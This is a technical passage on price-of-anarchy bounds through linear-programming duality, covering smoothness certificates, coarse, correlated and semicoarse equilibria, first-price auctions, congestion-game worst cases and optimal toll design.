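subject to p·C(s*) + Σᵢ Σₐ zᵢ(a)·gᵢ(a, s) ≥ C(s) for every outcome s,
and zᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every i and a.

Under the constraint, an outcome can cost more than p times the optimum only if some players would save enough by switching. Averaging the constraint over an equilibrium σ shows that a feasible solution proves the bound. The average savings are at most zero and the multipliers are non-negative, so the term weighting the savings by the multipliers is at most zero, which leaves p·C(s*) ≥ E[C(s)].

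The converse follows from strong duality. The primal is feasible because every finite game has an equilibrium, and its value is finite because there are finitely many outcomes. The best dual solution therefore has the same value as the worst equilibrium, and its multipliers remain feasible if p is raised. So certificates are complete, meaning that a bound p holds exactly when a certificate of value p exists.

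The argument works for any equilibrium concept that consists of homogeneous linear inequalities. For correlated equilibria, a certificate has a multiplier zᵢ(a, b) for each player i and each pair of a recommended action a and an alternative b. The dual constraint becomes

p·C(s*) + Σᵢ Σ_b zᵢ(sᵢ, b)·gᵢ(b, s) ≥ C(s).

The weight on a switch to b can now depend on the player's action in s. A coarse certificate is the special case in which the weight is the same for every such action. Allowing this dependence can lower p, but the resulting bound relies on players responding optimally to their recommendations.

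A game with k players and m actions each has mᵏ outcomes. With ten players and four actions each, the linear program has about a million variables but only 40 equilibrium conditions for coarse correlated equilibria, or 120 for correlated equilibria. A computer can solve the program directly for small games. For larger games, and for infinite classes of games, a proof needs a formula for the multipliers.

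### Smoothness as a single multiplier

Suppose that a certificate uses only the switches to s*, and gives every player the same multiplier z. The dual constraint is then

p·C(s*) + z·(C(s) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ C(s) for every outcome s.

This is the smoothness inequality in other variables. Rearranging that inequality and adding C(s) to both sides gives

λ·C(s*) + C(s) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ (1 − μ)·C(s).

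Dividing by 1 − μ, which is positive, and setting p = λ/(1 − μ) and z = 1/(1 − μ) gives the dual constraint. Conversely, any certificate with z > 0 gives a smoothness pair with μ = 1 − 1/z and λ = p/z. For congestion games with affine costs, the pair (5/3, 1/3) corresponds to p = 5/2 and z = 3/2.

A dual with one multiplier z belongs to a primal with one equilibrium condition:

E[C(s)] ≤ E[Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

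Nadav and Roughgarden call a distribution that satisfies this condition an average coarse correlated equilibrium. The players' regrets against s* must add up to at most zero, but a single player's regret can be positive. She may be able to lower her cost by switching to her action in s*, as long as the others would lose at least as much in total by switching to theirs.

By strong duality, the best smoothness bound for a game equals the price of anarchy over its average coarse correlated equilibria. Smoothness here has to hold only for the fixed optimal outcome s*, not for every pair of outcomes. No pair (λ, μ) corresponds to z = 0, but small positive values of z give bounds arbitrarily close to the bound at z = 0. The best bound may therefore require unbounded parameters, as Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023) note in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*.

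The theorem limits how good smoothness bounds can be. If an average coarse correlated equilibrium has a high cost relative to the optimum, no choice of λ and μ can prove a bound below that ratio, even if every coarse correlated equilibrium has a much lower cost.

### Two jobs on two machines

Nadav and Roughgarden use a game with two jobs to show that the limit can matter. The heavy job has weight 2, the light job has weight 1, and each chooses one of two machines. At loads of 1, 2 and 3, machine 1 has latencies of 1, 2 and 3, and machine 2 has latencies of 1, 2 and 4. A job's cost is its weight times the latency of its machine. The optimal outcome s* puts the heavy job on machine 1 and the light job on machine 2.

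| Machines of heavy and light job | Total cost | Heavy job's saving from switching to machine 1 | Light job's saving from switching to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (s*) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 |

(The sketch in the paper gives the optimal cost as 3, but the bounds it reports follow from 5.)

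With one multiplier, the four dual constraints are

5p ≥ 5,
5p − 5z ≥ 5,
5p + 2z ≥ 9,
5p + 4z ≥ 12.

At z = 7/9 and p = 16/9, the constraints for "2 and 1" and "2 and 2" hold with equality, and the other two are slack. No smaller p is possible, because adding 4/9 of the first constraint to 5/9 of the second cancels z and leaves 5p ≥ 80/9, so p ≥ 16/9. The same weights give the worst distribution, which puts probability 4/9 on "2 and 1" and 5/9 on "2 and 2". Under this distribution, the heavy job would save 4/3 on average by always using machine 1, and the light job would lose 4/3 by always using machine 2, so the regrets add up to zero even though the heavy job has a good reason to switch.

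Giving each job its own multiplier rules this out. With z₁ for the heavy job and z₂ for the light one, the constraints become

5p ≥ 5,
5p − 2z₁ − 3z₂ ≥ 5,
5p + 2z₂ ≥ 9,
5p + 4z₁ ≥ 12.

At (z₁, z₂) = (23/24, 5/12) and p = 49/30, the left sides of the last three inequalities are 49/6 − 23/12 − 5/4 = 5, 49/6 + 5/6 = 9 and 49/6 + 23/6 = 12, so all three are tight. Adding them with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 cancels both multipliers and leaves 5p ≥ 49/6, so no certificate of this kind gives a better bound. The bound has fallen from about 1.78 to 1.63.

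It is still not the exact value for coarse correlated equilibria, because it ignores the heavy job's switch to machine 2 and the light job's switch to machine 1. With all four switches allowed, the best certificate has value 113/75, or about 1.51. One choice of multipliers is 67/60 and 19/30 for the heavy job's switches to machines 1 and 2, 1/10 for the light job's switch to machine 2, and zero for its switch to machine 1, which makes all four dual constraints hold with equality. A mixed Nash equilibrium attains the bound. In this equilibrium, the heavy job picks machine 1 with probability 3/5 and the light job picks machine 1 with probability 2/3, for an expected cost of 113/15.

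The gap between the bounds from one multiplier and from two can be arbitrarily large. If the latency of machine 2 at load 3 rises from 4 to a large number H, the multipliers (3/2, 0) still prove a bound of 9/5 for every H, but the best bound with a single multiplier exceeds H/5. This is because the smoothness condition adds the two jobs' regrets together. In the outcome "2 and 1", the light job would lose H − 1 by switching to machine 2, and this loss offsets the heavy job's regret in the outcome that costs 3H.

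For symmetric games, Nadav and Roughgarden remark without proof that the gap vanishes. In these games all players have the same actions, and a player's cost depends only on her own action and on how many players choose each action. An averaging argument proves this when s* gives every player the same action. Randomly permuting the players' roles in any average coarse correlated equilibrium keeps the expected total cost the same and makes each player's regret equal to the average regret, which is at most zero.

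The remark fails for some games in which s* splits the players. Suppose two jobs of weight 1 choose between two machines. Machine 1 has latency 1 with one job and 2 with two, machine 2 has latency 1 with one job and 10 with two, and s* puts one job on each. A single multiplier gives a bound of 109/19 ≈ 5.74. Using separate multipliers, 162/91 for the job that s* assigns to machine 1 and 2/91 for the other, lowers the bound to 181/91 ≈ 1.99.

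Separate multipliers therefore help most when a few players have much more to lose from switching than the rest. They cannot improve the worst-case bound over all congestion games with cost functions from a given set because, by Roughgarden's completeness theorem, smoothness already gives the exact bound.

### Correlated and coarse equilibria of a first-price auction

Adding conditions to the primal can only shrink the set of equilibria and improve the guarantee. For example, adding the correlated-equilibrium conditions removes all inefficiency from a single-item first-price auction with known values.

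Feldman and colleagues prove this with a deviation that depends on the recommended bid. Let v₂ be the second-highest value, and suppose the item sometimes sells for less than v₂. Consider the sales at prices close to the lowest price that occurs. At least one of the two bidders with the highest values wins at most half of them. Whenever this bidder receives a recommendation in that low range, she can bid slightly above the range instead. She then wins all these sales and pays only slightly more for the ones she would have won anyway. This raises her utility, so the item can't sell for less than v₂ in a correlated equilibrium.

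The price is therefore always at least v₂. A bidder whose value is below the highest can't gain by winning. If she ever won at exactly v₂, the bidder with the highest value would do better by bidding slightly more. So every correlated equilibrium has the same winners and payments as a mixture of pure Nash equilibria.

A bidder limited to a fixed deviation cannot target the low prices in this way, so coarse equilibria can be inefficient. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2, and the loser always bids just below the winner.

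| Probability | Approximate price | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | 0.1 | Alice |
| 3% | 0.5 | Bob |
| 11% | 0.8 | Bob |
| 19% | 0.9 | Bob |
| 63% | 1 | Bob |

Alice earns 0.02·1 + 0.02·0.9 = 0.038 on average. Her best fixed bid is just above 0.9, which would win 37% of the time and earn 0.037. Bob earns 1.016, and would earn 1 by always bidding 1. Neither would gain by switching to a fixed bid, and neither ever bids above their value. The item goes to Alice 4% of the time, so welfare is 1.96 out of a possible 2. The expected price is about 0.91, less than the second-highest value.

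The worst case without overbidding is the fraction of about 0.813 mentioned earlier. To derive it, scale the highest value to 1 and let the second-highest be v. Let α and β be the equilibrium utilities of these two bidders, and let F(x) be the probability that the price is at most x. If the high bidder always bid slightly more than x, she would win with probability at least F(x). Her equilibrium condition therefore gives F(x) ≤ α/(1 − x), and the other bidder's gives F(x) ≤ β/(v − x). These inequalities limit how often the price can be low, so they put a floor under the expected revenue:

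revenue ≥ ∫ (1 − min{1, α/(1 − x), β/(v − x)}) dx,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1, and a bound whose denominator is not positive drops out of the minimum. Since nobody overbids, the high bidder could also win every time by bidding just above v, which gives α ≥ 1 − v. Welfare is at least α + β plus the revenue. Minimising this sum over α, β and v gives 0.8136, with α ≈ 0.274 and v ≈ 0.726. A matching equilibrium exists, and the bidder with the lower value wins about 68% of the time in it.

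If overbidding is allowed, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, and the random bid used to prove it is a certificate in the sense of this section. The bid's density at x is the multiplier on the equilibrium condition that the high bidder can't gain by switching to the fixed bid x. Because bids are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral.

The worst-case loss is larger for revenue than for welfare. In the earlier example, bidders with values 1 and 0 always submit the same random bid. If both instead value the item at 1 and each wins half the time, each earns 1/e, and again no fixed bid does better. Welfare is 1 because either winner is optimal, so the seller receives only 1 − 2/e, or about 26% of the second-highest value. Feldman and colleagues prove that no coarse equilibrium yields a smaller fraction. With n bidders who have the same value, the lowest possible revenue is 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ times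 that value, which is about 59% for three bidders and 91% for five.

### Which conditions learning algorithms satisfy

Vanishing regret guarantees only the coarse conditions, but a particular learning algorithm may satisfy more. Anagnostides and Sandholm find one such case in games where smoothness proves that every equilibrium is fully efficient. In the payoff convention this means λ = 1 + μ, and smoothness then gives

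Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − W(s) ≥ (1 + μ)·(W(s*) − W(s)) ≥ 0

at every outcome s, where μ > −1. The players' regrets can therefore never add up to less than zero.

Suppose every player uses optimistic gradient ascent, which adjusts her strategy on the assumption that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's. With small enough steps, the sum of the regrets is at most a constant minus a multiple of the total squared movement of the strategies. Since the sum is at least zero, the total squared movement stays bounded no matter how long play continues. The players must therefore barely move in some round, and a player who barely moves is close to a best response. Within T rounds, there is one in which the squares of the players' possible gains from changing strategy add up to at most a constant divided by T. Play in that round is close to a Nash equilibrium, which smoothness bounds were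 designed to avoid assuming.

The condition covers two-player zero-sum games, and an approximate version covers some many-player games where no individual has much influence. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that testing the condition can be hard, since deciding whether the sum of regrets against a given outcome can be negative is NP-hard in games with a compact description. The program for average coarse correlated equilibria has only one equilibrium constraint, but it still has a variable for each outcome. Anagnostides and Sandholm also show that another algorithm, clairvoyant gradient descent, can beat the smoothness bound while its average play converges to the coarse correlated equilibria.

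Ordinary projected gradient ascent follows a simpler rule. In round t, player i has a mixed strategy xᵢᵗ, a list of probabilities for her actions. She updates it to

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵢᵗ + ηₜ·∇ᵢuᵢ(xᵗ)],

where ηₜ is the step size. The gradient lists the expected payoff of each action against the others' current strategies, so better actions gain probability. The projection Π returns the result to the nearest valid probability distribution. With steps proportional to 1/√t, average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria. It need not approach the correlated ones. In auction experiments, however, gradient-based algorithms usually end up near a Nash equilibrium, which the coarse conditions alone do not explain.

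The additional conditions come from a theorem by Ahunbay (2024) in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*. The simplest case is in continuous time, when the strategies stay away from the boundary and each player moves in the direction of her payoff gradient. Let h be any smooth function of the strategies. Then h changes at the rate Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢh, ∇ᵢuᵢ⟩, which is also the rate at which payoffs would rise if each player shifted her strategy slightly in the direction ∇ᵢh. The average of this rate over a period of length T is the total change in h divided by T, which tends to zero as T grows because h is bounded. Players who follow their gradients therefore have no long-run regret against shifts along the gradient of h. At the boundary, the theorem requires these shifts to point inward, so that no probability becomes negative.

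The average coarse correlated condition fits this scheme. If h is minus half the squared distance from the current strategies to s*, its gradient points from each player's strategy towards her optimal action, so the rate of change of h equals the sum of the players' regrets against s*.

### Semicoarse correlated equilibria

Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out which of these conditions can go into a linear program over outcomes. The condition must be linear in the probabilities σ(s), which leads them to quadratic functions h of one player's strategy. They call a distribution that satisfies all the resulting conditions a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. Two families of deviations generate the whole set:

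- **Subset deviations.** Choose a set S of the player's actions that leaves out at least one. Whenever she would play an action in S, she plays a uniformly random action outside S instead. She leaves her other actions unchanged.
- **Cycle deviations.** Arrange some of the player's actions in a cycle. Whenever she would play an action on the cycle, she moves to one of its two neighbours with probability 1/2 each. She leaves her other actions unchanged.

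If S contains every action except a, the subset deviation is simply a switch to the fixed action a. The semicoarse conditions therefore include all the coarse ones. On the other hand, every deviation in the two families depends only on the player's own recommended action, so a correlated equilibrium withstands all of them. The sets are nested as follows:

correlated ⊆ semicoarse ⊆ coarse correlated.

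In their main text, Ahunbay and Bichler describe the semicoarse set as a subset of the correlated equilibria, but their definitions imply the order above. If every player has only two actions, as in the game with two jobs, the three sets are the same.

A game with two rows and three columns shows that the extra conditions can rule out some coarse correlated equilibria. The row player always earns zero. The column player earns 1 for Left if the row is Top, 1 for Right if the row is Bottom, and zero otherwise. Suppose each row occurs half the time, and the column player matches it except when she plays Middle. A fixed switch to Left or Right would earn her 1/2, so she can play Middle up to half the time in a coarse correlated equilibrium. The subset deviation with S = {Middle} replaces Middle with Left or Right at random, which earns an expected 1/2 whenever she uses it, so Middle must have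 probability zero in a semicoarse equilibrium.

No other linear deviation can be added to the set for all games. If at least two players have three or more actions, then for any deviation outside the set that is linear in the player's mixed strategy, Ahunbay and Bichler construct a game in which gradient dynamics cycle forever and the player has positive regret against that deviation. They do this by embedding rock-paper-scissors in the larger game.

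The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of actions. A player with ten actions has 1,022 subset deviations and far more cycles. With some auxiliary variables, though, a linear program of size polynomial in the payoff table describes the same set. Ahunbay and Bichler found its dual more numerically stable than the primal in practice.

### Price competition and the bid grid

The main application is Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product post prices and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. Firms that tie for the lowest price share the demand equally. Prices lie on the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The profit function gives the profit a firm earns at each price if it serves the market alone.

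Ahunbay and Bichler prove that if at least two firms share the lowest marginal cost and their profit function is strictly concave, every outcome that occurs in a semicoarse equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium. At least two of the lowest-cost firms then charge their cost or one grid step more. If the profit function is only weakly concave, the proof needs at least three lowest-cost firms.

The proof is a dual certificate for a different objective. The primal maximises the total probability of outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, so a certificate of value zero shows that these outcomes never occur. The multipliers must make the weighted sum of gains from deviating positive at every non-Nash outcome and non-negative at every Nash equilibrium.

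The case of two lowest-cost firms that both charge ℓ steps above cost, with ℓ at least 2, shows why concavity matters. Let π(j) be the profit from serving the market alone at j steps above cost. Each firm earns π(ℓ)/2. If one firm instead picks a price at random from the ℓ − 1 grid prices strictly between cost and the current price, it earns the average of π(1), …, π(ℓ − 1). Strict concavity and π(0) = 0 make this average larger than π(ℓ)/2, so the firm gains by deviating.

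When demand is constant, π(j) is proportional to j and the average is exactly π(ℓ)/2, so two firms gain nothing from the deviation. With three firms, each earns only π(ℓ)/3, so undercutting is profitable again. The full certificate combines deviations to several ranges of low prices, and Ahunbay and Bichler choose the multipliers one price at a time, starting from the lowest.

A first-price auction is the same game with constant demand, where a bid b corresponds to the price 1 − b and a value v to the cost 1 − v. So if at least three bidders share the highest value, every outcome of a semicoarse equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium. In each of these outcomes, at least two of these bidders bid their value or one step below it.

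For two bidders with value 1, the result depends on the bid grid. Ahunbay and Bichler solved the linear program on a grid with n = 50. When the grid was evenly spaced, they found a semicoarse equilibrium with bids far from 1. When they squared each bid, which makes the grid denser near zero, the solution concentrated on the two highest bids. A random bid above the current one tends to be lower on the squared grid, because more of the bids in that range are at its lower end. This makes outbidding profitable where it only broke even on the evenly spaced grid.

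Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria do not have this sensitivity. For example, duplicating an action leaves both sets essentially unchanged because it gives a player no new options. But it changes the path of gradient ascent, which treats the copies as separate coordinates. Ahunbay and Bichler show that giving lower bids more copies than higher ones restores the convergence result for two bidders. A prediction based on semicoarse equilibria therefore depends partly on how a programmer has encoded the actions.

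These results show which equilibria gradient ascent can reach, but they don't directly improve a welfare guarantee. With only two bidders who both value the item at 1, every sale has the optimal welfare of 1, so the extra conditions affect only the price. The average price can be as low as 0.26 in a coarse equilibrium but stays close to 1 in a Nash equilibrium. The same linear program could minimise welfare instead, but Ahunbay and Bichler leave open how much better the price of anarchy is for players who use gradient ascent.

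## Linear programs over whole classes of congestion games

Nadav and Roughgarden's linear program finds the worst equilibrium of one fixed game. Proving a guarantee for all congestion games with affine costs this way would require a separate program for each of infinitely many games. In *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions*, Bilò (2011) avoids this by treating the equilibrium and the optimum as constants and the cost functions as variables. The program's solution then describes the worst game, and a single dual solution can give a guarantee for the whole class.

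### Resource types as variables

We can restrict attention to costs of the form cₑ(x) = aₑx, because private roads can replace a constant term bₑ. Each player gets her own road, with cost bₑ times its load, and uses it whenever she uses e. Its load is then 1, so it adds bₑ to her cost, as the constant term did.

Let xₑ be the load on resource e at an equilibrium, and yₑ its load at the optimum. With the loads fixed, the equilibrium cost Σₑ aₑxₑ² and the optimal cost Σₑ aₑyₑ² are both linear in the coefficients aₑ. So are the equilibrium conditions. A player who switches to her optimal action finds at most xₑ + 1 users on each resource, so adding up the players' conditions gives

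Σₑ aₑxₑ² ≤ Σₑ aₑyₑ(xₑ + 1).

Two resources with the same pair of loads play the same role in all three expressions. Let θ(x, y) be the sum of aₑ over all resources with load x at the equilibrium and y at the optimum. After scaling the optimal cost to 1, the search for the worst game becomes

maximise Σ θ(x, y)·x²
subject to Σ θ(x, y)·y² = 1,
Σ θ(x, y)·(x² − y(x + 1)) ≤ 0,
and θ(x, y) ≥ 0 for all whole numbers x and y.

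Every pure equilibrium of every affine game gives a feasible solution, whatever the network and the number of players, and the objective is its ratio to the optimum. The program has infinitely many variables but only two constraints, so its dual has only two variables:

minimise p
subject to p·y² + z·(x² − y(x + 1)) ≥ x² for all whole numbers x and y,
and z ≥ 0.

The values p = 5/2 and z = 3/2 match the smoothness pair (5/3, 1/3). With these values, each dual constraint simplifies to 5y² + x² − 3xy − 3y ≥ 0, the inequality for whole numbers from the smoothness proof.

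The dual also shows what a worst game must look like. Apart from unused resources, the constraints are tight only at (x, y) = (1, 1) and (2, 1). By complementary slackness, an optimal θ uses only these two types, and the equilibrium constraint holds with equality because z is positive. This leaves

θ(1, 1) + θ(2, 1) = 1 and −θ(1, 1) + θ(2, 1) = 0.

Each type therefore has weight 1/2, and the objective is 1/2 + 4/2 = 5/2.

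### A three-player game with ratio 5/2

The program requires only the sum of the players' equilibrium conditions to hold, whereas in a real equilibrium each condition must hold separately. In a symmetric game the two requirements are equivalent, because all players face the same condition. One such game has three players and six roads g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each with a cost equal to its load. Player i has two actions, the equilibrium action {gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₊₁} and the optimal action {gᵢ, hᵢ}, where the indices wrap around from 3 to 1.

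| Player | Equilibrium action | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₂, h₃, h₂ | g₁, h₁ |
| 2 | g₃, h₁, h₃ | g₂, h₂ |
| 3 | g₁, h₂, h₁ | g₃, h₃ |

If everyone plays the equilibrium action, each g-road has one user and each h-road has two, so each player pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If player 1 switches to g₁ and h₁, she shares g₁ with player 3 and h₁ with players 2 and 3, and pays 2 + 3 = 5. She gains nothing by switching, and by symmetry neither do the others. At the optimum, every road has one user and each player pays 2. The total costs are therefore 15 at equilibrium and 6 at the optimum, a ratio of 5/2. The g-roads are of type (1, 1) and the h-roads of type (2, 1), in the equal proportions that the program requires.

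Three roads are enough if their costs differ. In a game from Bilò, roads e₁, e₂ and e₃ cost 5, 2 and 3 times their loads. The three players use {e₁, e₂}, {e₂, e₃} and {e₃} at the equilibrium, and {e₃}, {e₁} and {e₂} at the optimum. At the equilibrium they pay 9, 10 and 6, and each would pay the same after switching alone to their optimal road. The equilibrium total is 25, and the optimal total is 10. Road e₁ has type (1, 1) and the other two have type (2, 1), so each type again has a total coefficient of 5.

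Players who learn are unlikely to stay at the bad equilibrium of the six-road game. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that if a player's two opponents play their optimal actions with probabilities q and q′, her equilibrium action costs 2q + 2q′ more than her optimal one. The two actions tie if both opponents are certain to play their equilibrium actions, and otherwise the optimal action is strictly better. Learning rules that steadily lower the potential Φ therefore lead away from the bad equilibrium.

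### Approximate equilibria and steeper costs

The same program handles approximate equilibria, in which no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The only change is a factor of 1 + ε in front of y(x + 1). Let

ψ = (1 + ε + √(ε² + 6ε + 5))/2,

and let m be ψ rounded down to a whole number. For players of equal size, Bilò's dual solution proves the bound

(1 + ε)(m² + 3m + 1)/(2m − ε),

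with tight constraints at (m, 1) and (m + 1, 1). Earlier work had established this value, with matching examples, through a longer proof. When ε is below 1/3, m is 1 and the bound equals 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which also follows from the smoothness pair (5/3, 1/3). For larger ε the worst games use more crowded resources, and other multipliers do better. At ε = 1/2, for example, the old pair gives 5, while the new one gives about 4.71.

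For weighted players the bound is ψ², which is about 2.618 at ε = 0. It equals the bound for unweighted players whenever ψ is a whole number. For example, both are 4 at ε = 1/3. Bilò found weighted games that match the ψ² bound for infinitely many values of ε, but not for all.

Quadratic and cubic costs only change the powers of x and y in the program. For these costs Bilò studied players of equal size, and also used the method to bound two other quantities. The first is the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the optimum. The second is the cost after a single round in which players enter one at a time and each picks her best action given the choices of the players already present.

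| Cost functions | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | One round of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2.5 | 1.577 | 4.236 |
| Quadratic | 9.583 | at most 2.362 | at most 37.59 |
| Cubic | 41.54 | at most 3.322 | at most 527.3 |

The affine values are exact and were already known. Sebastian Aland and colleagues had found the values for the worst equilibrium by other means. The four upper bounds in the lower right were the first of their kind.

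The bounds for the best equilibrium need an extra constraint, because no one knows a set of linear conditions that singles out the best equilibrium. Bilò uses the equilibrium that minimises Rosenthal's potential Φ instead. The potential is linear in the coefficients, so the condition that Φ is no higher there than at the optimum can go into the program. For quadratic costs this adds

Σ θ(x, y)·(x(x + 1)(2x + 1) − y(y + 1)(2y + 1)) ≤ 0.

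Multipliers of 0.318 on this constraint and 0.454 on the equilibrium constraint prove the bound of 2.362. (Bilò prints the second as 0.453, but with that value the dual constraint fails at loads in the thousands.) His best examples have ratios of only 2.186 for quadratic costs and 2.756 for cubic costs. The gap may mean that the potential minimiser is not the best equilibrium, or that the program still omits some of the minimiser's properties.

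### Why a matching game always exists

After finding the best λ and μ for a smoothness proof, one still has to construct a game that attains the bound to prove that the bound is not too high. Bilò (2018), in *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy*, shows that a larger version of the linear program makes this step unnecessary.

With n players, a resource is determined by the set P of players who use it at the equilibrium, the set Q who use it at the optimum, and its cost function. There are 2ⁿ choices for each set, so Bilò builds a model with 4ⁿ resources, one for each pair (P, Q). Each player has two actions, one for the equilibrium and one for the optimum. The variables are the coefficients of the cost functions, and each player has her own equilibrium constraint.

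Any feasible solution of this program gives the coefficients of a game. The constraints ensure that no player gains by switching to her only other action, so the intended equilibrium is an equilibrium of that game. Conversely, an equilibrium and an optimum of any n-player game can be represented in this way, with coefficients of zero for the pairs (P, Q) that do not occur. The optimal value of the program is therefore exactly the worst ratio, and by strong duality an optimal dual solution proves it.

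The dual solution also covers randomised play. For a random outcome, each resource's dual constraint is an average of the constraints for fixed outcomes, which already hold, so the worst ratio is the same for ε-approximate pure and ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibria. Bilò's theorem allows costs that fall as more players join, as when users split a fixed fee. It also applies when players care about one another's costs, or when planners want to minimise the highest cost instead of the total.

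This generality makes the model large, with 64 resources for three players and more than a million for ten. The model proves that a matching game exists, but it is too large to be a practical way to find one.

### Tolls and generalised smoothness

Roughgarden's completeness theorem for smoothness assumes that the players' costs add up to the social cost. Tolls break this assumption because each driver minimises her delay plus her toll, while the planner counts only the delay, since tolls just transfer money. Jᵢ(s) denotes player i's delay plus toll, and C(s) denotes the total delay of all players.

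The smoothness proof starts from the equation C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s). With tolls it has to start from C(s) ≤ Σᵢ Jᵢ(s), and the difference between the two sides is lost. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, prove that the resulting bound is strictly too high for any game in which the players' payments exceed the social cost at every outcome. In such a game there is a number γ > 1 with Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) ≥ γ·C(s) for all s. The usual steps then give

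γ·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

so the ratio is at most λ/(γ − μ), which is less than λ/(1 − μ).

The loss can be large even when the tolls have no effect. Suppose every driver on an affine network pays a toll equal to her delay. Each driver's cost doubles, so nobody's choice changes and the price of anarchy is still 5/2. But the smoothness inequality is now 2y(x + 1) ≤ λy² + μx². The best pair (λ, μ) is (22/5, 2/5), which gives a bound of 22/3, or about 7.3. With subsidies, the drivers' costs can add up to less than the social cost, and the standard definition of smoothness does not apply.

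Chandan and colleagues repair the definition by subtracting what the players currently pay. A game is (λ, μ)-generalised smooth if

Σᵢ Jᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

for every two outcomes s and s*. At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least the second, so the left side is at least C(s), and the bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. In the variables p and z of the previous section, the inequality becomes

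p·C(s*) + z·(Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ C(s).

This is the earlier one-multiplier certificate, except that the savings now include tolls. Doubling every payment halves z and leaves p unchanged. When the payments add up to the social cost, generalised and ordinary smoothness are the same.

### An exact program for a given number of players

The program over pairs (x, y) gives 5/2 for any number of players, but two-player games cannot reach that ratio. A resource of type (2, 1) needs two users at the equilibrium and a third player who would join them by switching to her optimal strategy. With only two players, the one who uses the resource at the optimum already uses it at the equilibrium, so her switch does not increase its load.

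In a longer version of their paper, Chandan and colleagues correct for this with a third number r, which counts the players who use the resource in both outcomes. Let C(x) be the social cost of a resource with load x, and F(x) what each user pays there. If each player switches alone, r of them keep paying F(x) and the other y − r pay F(x + 1). The program is

maximise ρ
subject to C(y) − ρ·C(x) + ν·[(x − r)·F(x) − (y − r)·F(x + 1)] ≥ 0,
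and ν ≥ 0,

with one constraint for each allowed triple (x, y, r) and each pair of functions C and F from which the resources in the class are built. A triple is allowed if r is at most x and y, and the number of players involved, x + y − r, is between 1 and n. Dividing the earlier dual constraint by p gives the same form, with ρ = 1/p and ν = z/p. The price of anarchy is exactly 1/ρ.

With m pairs of functions, the program has two variables and on the order of mn² constraints. The number grows with n² rather than n³, even though there are three loads, because each constraint is linear in r and only the smallest or largest allowed r can matter. To prove the value exact, Chandan and colleagues take two constraints that determine the solution and arrange the corresponding resources in two cycles, as Roughgarden did, with an overlap of r between each player's two actions. The worst game has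 at most 2n resources.

For affine costs and two players, the program gives a price of anarchy of 2, and a small game attains this value. Each player can take her own road, or take the other player's road together with a private detour that always costs 1. The cost of each main road equals the number of players on it. If both players take the other's road, each has cost 1 + 1 = 2. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to her own road shares it with the other player and still has cost 2. If both take their own roads, each has cost 1.

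Five players are enough to reach the known price-of-anarchy limits for polynomial costs of every degree up to five, at the precision Chandan and colleagues report. They also solved the program for a formula that traffic engineers use, in which delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of load to road capacity. For 50 drivers and capacities from 1 to 50, the price of anarchy is about 36. The bound for arbitrary polynomials of degree four is about 268, so restricting the class to realistic functions lowers it by a factor of more than seven.

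### Designing tolls and utilities

To find the best tolls, treat the payments F(1), …, F(n) as unknowns. The program then contains products of ν and F, but multiplying all payments by a constant does not change the equilibria. The products can therefore serve as the new variables, and the program is linear again:

maximise ρ
subject to C(y) − ρ·C(x) + (x − r)·F(x) − (y − r)·F(x + 1) ≥ 0 for every allowed triple.

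The toll at load x is F(x), after any rescaling, minus the delay. If the costs in the class are combinations of several basic functions, each basic function has its own linear program, and the price of anarchy of the class is the worst of the programs' values.

This last property is special to the optimal payments. Chandan and colleagues give an example with three players and two kinds of resources. The price of anarchy is 2.5 for games with only the first kind and 2.0 for games with only the second, but it can reach 2.6 in a game that mixes them, because the best proofs for the two kinds use different multipliers. The design programs fix ν at 1 for every kind of resource, so the separate proofs can be combined into one for the mixed game.

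For affine costs and 100 players, Chandan and colleagues compare four policies:

| Toll | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| Marginal cost | 3.00 |
| Best toll that does not vary with the load | 2.15 |
| Best toll based on the road's own cost function | 2.012 |

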